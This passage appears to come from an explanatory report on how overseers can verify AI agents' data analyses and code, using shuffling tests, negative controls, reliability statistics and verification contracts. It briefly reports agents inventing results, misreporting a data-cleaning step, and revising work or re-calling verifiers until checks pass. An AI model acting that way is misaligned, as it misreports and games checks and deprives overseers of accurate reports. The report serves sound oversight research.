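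2. Add 5 points to the score of every pupil now labelled as tutored, but leave absences as the database stores them.
3. Run the analysis, including all joins and cleaning.
4. Repeat this many times and average the estimates.

Suppose one pupil in seven missed the test and the code counts absences as 0. Only six in seven of the pupils labelled as tutored then gain 5 points, so the average estimate is about 4.3 instead of 5. The check catches this error only if whoever builds the test data knows that 0 means absent. An agent that also adds 5 points to the zeros will get the expected answer and miss the error. The check would also miss a few duplicated pupils, because they are equally likely to end up in either group.

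Shuffling the labels without planting an effect tests whether the analysis finds effects that do not exist. Suppose a faulty join lists every pupil four times. The estimated gap does not change, but the software counts four times as many pupils and halves the standard error. About a third of the shuffles look statistically significant, instead of one in twenty. The test catches this fault only if the overseer shuffles the labels before the join, so that all four copies of a pupil get the same label.

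Shuffling the data can test the analyst as well as the code. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link to attitudes about welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported different effects, and the gap between them was 40% as large as on the real data. That gap must have come from the agents' choices. But shuffling also removes any earlier differences between the groups, so it can't show whether those differences explain the original result.

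An overseer can check the analysis with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. For example, an analysis might estimate the effect of tutoring by comparing the average scores of tutored pupils and others. If the tutored pupils averaged 65 and the others 60 in the year before tutoring began, the same comparison would show a 5-point effect that tutoring could not have caused. Gao and Xiao used this kind of check in a second project, in which they reanalysed ten published studies. For one study, 91 of 192 alternative analyses supported the published conclusion, but only one of the 91 also passed a check on outcomes from before the event under study.

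The controls themselves can be faulty. In the same project, one agent built a negative control that the real effect had contaminated, and another used an invalid shuffling procedure. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, but a separate agent caught them when it reviewed the code. Before relying on a negative control, an overseer should ask why the treatment could not have influenced it.

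Changing the units or row order of the data is a simple way to use metamorphic relations. Reordering is especially useful for data collected over time, because code may assume that the oldest record comes first. If the code sorts the records by date, their order in the file should make no difference. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found data loaded in reverse date order and records that the code had silently dropped.

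The same reviewers found reports whose numbers did not match the output of the submitted code. A second agent can expose these mismatches by recalculating the results from the raw files. This also exposes results that an agent invented, as some did in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs. The second agent needs the original question and files, not the first agent's cleaned data. If it records row counts and totals after every step, as in Hatton's comparison, the overseer can see where the two analyses start to differ.

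### How common are silent errors?

Silent errors are common even when an agent repeatedly checks its own work. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined one such agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 data tasks with known answers. In 405 of them (38%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal, without reporting a problem. In one task, it had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It did not specify which rows belonged together, so every entry in one list was paired with every entry in the other, producing 25 rows instead of five. In another task, a join dropped a whole year of data.

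Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each operation against what it has already recorded about the data. It rejects a join between two tables with several rows each unless the agent states how to match them. It also rejects a search for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". With this system, silent errors fell to 289.

Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A computer can often detect a bad join from the tables alone, whereas choosing the right data depends on what the question means. Both sets of results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rates may differ for other models.

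Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured similar errors with Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Necula ran every question three times under each of four conditions:

| What the model received | Exactly right | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Question and name of the dataset | 27.8% | 64.8% |
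| Also a description of the dataset's codes | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Description and up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Description and up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

Error messages did not produce more right answers than the extra attempts alone. They can show why a program crashed, but not that it used the wrong population or unit. Even in the best condition, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

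Necula's own checks produced many false alarms at first because the original instructions did not say how to label rankings or units. The false alarms lowered the measured success rate in the third condition by 23.4 percentage points.

Most data are also messier than Eurostat's. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models notice missing values, outliers and inconsistencies without being told to look for them, notes that earlier tests mostly used clean tables. An overseer also can't rely on the agent's account of how it cleaned the data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reports that it excluded trial accounts, although the query it ran included them. The overseer should ask for the query and the number of records before and after each exclusion.

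In Necula's experiment, the description of the dataset made the largest difference to one kind of error, reducing the number of answers based on the wrong selection of data from 39 to 4 out of 90. In the tutoring study, one line in the instructions stating that 0 means absent could prevent the largest error.

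## How much confidence do passed checks justify?

An overseer who has checked a program and found nothing wrong still has to decide whether the checks were enough. The overseer can use probability theory to get a fairly definite answer if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a share *p* of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passed tests:

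(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A program that passes 3,000 tests fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs, with 95% confidence. If it passes only the 100 tests that QuickCheck runs by default, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

"95% confidence" here means that a program with a failure rate above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. It does not mean that a program that passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate within the limit. For example, if an agent submits twenty programs that each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass all 3,000 tests.

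In the missile-defence experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Many programs apparently shared a fault that caused failures on 419 of a million random cases. A program with this fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and it takes about 7,150 tests to expose the fault with 95% probability. If the program handled 1,000 inputs a day, it would fail about every 2.4 days.

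The cost of testing depends mainly on who or what judges the outputs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, all passed | Computer, 0.1 seconds per test | Person, one minute per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days | 50,000 hours |

These numbers apply only if no test fails. With one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also finds that each further failure greatly increases the testing needed.

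If the agent repairs the fault, the earlier tests were run on a different program. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out by testing is another long run without failures. Strictly, the overseer should restart the count of passed tests from zero, with new inputs.

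### When passed tests mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs are like those the program will receive in use. Suppose a loan program fails on every interest-free loan. A tester draws interest rates at random between 0% and 20%, to two decimal places, so on average only one test in 2,001 uses a rate of zero. The program has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 such tests. If it passes, the rule of three would seem to limit its failure rate to 0.3%. But if a tenth of a shop's loans are interest-free, the program will fail on a tenth of the shop's loans.

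Hand-picked tests don't give a failure rate, but they can be better at finding faults. A tester who thought of interest-free loans would have needed only one test to find the fault.

The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every wrong output. If a partial oracle detects only one in ten, 3,000 passed tests put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If it never detects a certain kind of error, no number of passed tests puts a bound on how common that error is.

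A very long run of passed tests can be a reason to trust the tests less. Salako and Zhao modelled assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated, for example because the tests were too easy or the oracle was missing failures. As the program passed more tests, the confidence they could justify in the worst case rose at first, then fell towards zero.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose an overseer is 95% sure that the test software works and that the program fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs, and sees a 5% chance that the test software passes everything. After 300,000 passed tests, the probability that the test software is broken is 51%, and after 500,000 it is 89%. A program with no faults would also pass every test, so these probabilities change if the overseer thinks the program might have none. The overseer can easily check the test software by running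 it on a program with a known fault.

### Adding up different checks

Most overseers combine several kinds of check, such as tests, a second program and a review. Bayes' rule shows how much the combination should change their minds. If *e* is the probability that the work is wrong before any checks, *m* is the probability that wrong work passes them all, and correct work always passes, then

P(wrong, given that it passed) = *em* / (*em* + 1 − *e*)

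Suppose *e* is 10%, and each of two checks misses 30% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| Checks passed | Wrong work that passes | Share of passed work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30 | 3.2% |
| Two checks with independent misses | 9 | 1.0% |
| Two checks, where the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 18 | 2.0% |
| Two checks that miss the same work | 30 | 3.2% |
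| Two checks, after the agent revised its work until any wrong version would pass | 100 | 10% |

The 60% in the third row is the overlap that Hossain and colleagues' figures imply for frontier AI judges. In the last row, both checks may be good, but passing them no longer adds confidence because the agent kept trying until something passed. A check that the agent has never seen would still reduce the share to 3.2%.

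False alarms hardly change these probabilities, but they waste work. If each of the two independent checks also rejected 5% of correct work, 1.1% of the work that passed would be wrong, and the checks would reject about 88 correct pieces.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If half of the agent's work on such tasks is wrong, two independent checks leave an 8% chance of error instead of 1%. An overseer can estimate this probability from experience. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight correct pieces of work in a row therefore justify the example's 10% starting probability of error. This assumes that the new task is like the earlier ones and that the earlier work really was correct.

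The share of wrong work that a check misses is harder to estimate. Planted faults give some idea, but nobody knows how closely they resemble the agent's real mistakes, so I would use the formula mainly to compare combinations of checks.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

The failure rates required of critical software are too low for testing to confirm. A common requirement for aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

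Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a system that should fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

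Testing can still take far too long when engineers repair faults and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which repairs had reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

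Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

They also give a simple rule for someone who has no prior opinion about a program. After it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

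These limits matter less for much of the software that people commission from agents, because it handles fewer inputs. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled only one input a month and each test took 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. They warn that judging the output often takes longer than running the program, so the 16-day figure depends on a fast oracle.

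Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that they never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible, but running more tests does not remove doubts about the test software and the oracle, so those doubts now matter more.

### Can proof or past experience fill the gap?

One reply is to prove a small part of the system correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. A much simpler backup can also shut down the reactor, and engineers might plausibly show that its design has no faults.

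The combined system fails only if both the main system and the backup fail. Let *p*_A be the probability that the main system fails when needed, and *p*_B the probability that the backup has any fault. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail is then at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

We can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Here, *p*_B is the probability that the backup has a fault, not a failure rate, and whether it has one doesn't depend on which emergency occurs.

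Both systems could still share a mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what "safe" requires. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of this:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest that testing could support *p*_A = 1 in 1,000, that proof and other analysis could support *p*_B = 1 in 100, and that 1 in 100,000 is a cautious value for *C*. The total is 2 in 100,000. Making both systems ten times better would only halve the total, because *C* would not change. They acknowledge that nobody has much experience of estimating *p*_B, so the figures are illustrative.

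A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London shows how such a shared mistake can arise. Two engines lost power because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to decide whether a fuel computer was working, and this mistake affected both the pump control and the warning.

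An overseer can use the same idea on a smaller scale. An agent might write a complicated timetabling program, with a short checker that has been proved correct examining every timetable. A bad timetable then passes only if the program makes a mistake and the checker is faulty, or if the constraints are wrong.

Another reply is to use evidence from before the tests. A program without faults never fails, so someone with good reason to be 90% sure that a program has none can be at least 90% sure that it will survive any number of runs. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, by contrast, someone with no prior opinion can be only 0.3% sure that a program that has passed 3,000 tests will survive another million runs.

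Strigini and Povyakalo combine evidence that a program has no faults with evidence about how often it fails in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Rushby (2014) proposes that certification works this way: following a standard gives confidence that the software has no faults, which supports a cautious prediction that it will not fail. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) calculates the lowest probability of future failure-free operation over a range of possible prior beliefs, so the result doesn't depend on one optimistic prior.

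This mathematics is sound, but it is hard to justify being 90% sure in the first place. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even ten flawless projects in a row give only a 92% chance that the next one will be flawless. In 2011, they complained that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices worked, and that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

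The safest response may be to depend less on the agent's work being correct. Under UK nuclear guidelines from 1991, assessors could never assume that critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to have a separate backup. An overseer can similarly limit the harm from an undetected error, for example by having an agent's payroll program prepare payments that someone can still cancel.

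### How critical industries organise evidence

Industries that depend on critical software have developed rules about who collects the evidence and how much they need. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three ways in which the verifier should be independent of the developer. Sion and April translate them for AI agents:

| Kind of independence | For an organisation | For an AI agent |
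|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier forms its own view of the problem | The verifier does not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, and may use another model |
| Managerial | The developer does not direct the verifier | The builder's software cannot start, configure or stop the verifier |
| Financial | The developer does not control the verifier's budget | The verifier earns no reward for the builder's success |

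Managerial independence is easy to overlook with agents. If a builder agent can call a verifier whenever it likes and stop once it gets a favourable result, keeping their contexts separate offers little protection.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more verification for software whose failure could do more harm. Its levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. At levels closer to A, people independent of the developers must do more of the verification.

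The standard's predecessors deliberately set no numerical limit on software errors. The explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, was that available methods did not give enough confidence in such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice is then used in place of evidence that nobody has. Some engineers reply that assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-delusion. I find Littlewood and Strigini more convincing, because even saying that one set of practices is safer than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen.

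An assurance case makes the reasoning behind a claim explicit by breaking the claim into smaller ones, giving evidence for each, and arguing why that evidence is enough. For example, the claim "no customer pays twice for one order" might rest on smaller claims about repeated clicks, lost connections and simultaneous requests. If the tests cover only the first two, a reader can see that evidence about simultaneous requests is missing.

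### A contract before the work and a list of gaps after it

Sion and April adapt this approach to agents. Before an agent writes any code, a person approves a verification contract, which states what someone must demonstrate before release. For each requirement, it lists guarantees that a test could disprove, the evidence needed for each, and any open questions.

In one example, a requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The guarantees include that the service rejects expired logins and never returns a deleted document. The evidence includes tests of long sequences of requests, and these tests must detect every mutant of the access-control code. An open question is whether an administrator may read everything.

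After the work, the verifier produces an assurance report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In the example, the document requirement is verified, but a payment requirement is violated, because a customer who retried after a delay paid twice. The report lists simultaneous retries on several copies of the service as not verified, because the test environment had only one copy. It recommends blocking the release, and a person decides whether to do so.

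It gives no overall trust score because Sion and April know of no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. The Bayesian example above produced a score only by assuming the miss rates and the overlap between the checks.

The proposal gives people a manageable amount to read, because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than with the amount of code. It also leaves them the decisions that testing can't settle. When they approve the contract, they judge whether the specification captures what they want, and when they accept an item marked "not verified", they judge whether the assumptions about the surroundings are safe enough.

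Nobody has yet tested whether this helps people make better decisions. Sion and April's experiment compared AI-written tests and produced no contracts or assurance reports. They call for a study of whether people judge when to release software better with an assurance report than with ordinary test results.

Other evidence suggests the effect could be good or bad. Readers in Virk and Liu's study noticed an omission more often when each step of an analysis had its own heading, so a separate list of gaps might help. But programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study missed about half of the incorrect assertions, and approving a guarantee requires a similar judgement. A contract can also omit a requirement that neither the agent nor the person thought of. None of the verifiers in Sion and April's experiment asked about administrators, although the example contract lists that question. An overseer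 should therefore write down a few important risks before reading the agent's draft, then check that the contract covers them.

Sion and April do report what the AI verification cost for their small services when the same model did it in a fresh context:

| What the verifier worked from | Extra tokens per service | Gain in planted faults detected, compared with the builder's tests |
|---|---|---|
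| Specification only | 67,400 | 5.5 percentage points |
| Specification and code together | 76,400 | 8.6 percentage points |
| Specification first, then code | 125,900 | 10.3 percentage points |

The most thorough arrangement used 65% more tokens than reading the specification and code together, and detected only 1.7 percentage points more faults. But its verifier also raised some of the questions that the document service's specification left open, while a verifier that saw the code from the start never did. If an overseer's specification may be unclear, those questions could be more useful than detecting the extra faults.

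The token counts leave out the time a person would need to approve a contract and read a report, and no figures exist for that. This time probably matters more than the tokens. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about 50 minutes on each code review, while the median machine-checked proof in Serbanuta and colleagues' study took 3.4 minutes. Sion and April suggest requiring the strictest evidence only for the greatest risks, as DO-178C does. A contract might require tests that detect every mutant of the access checks, but accept a few examples for a program that formats text.
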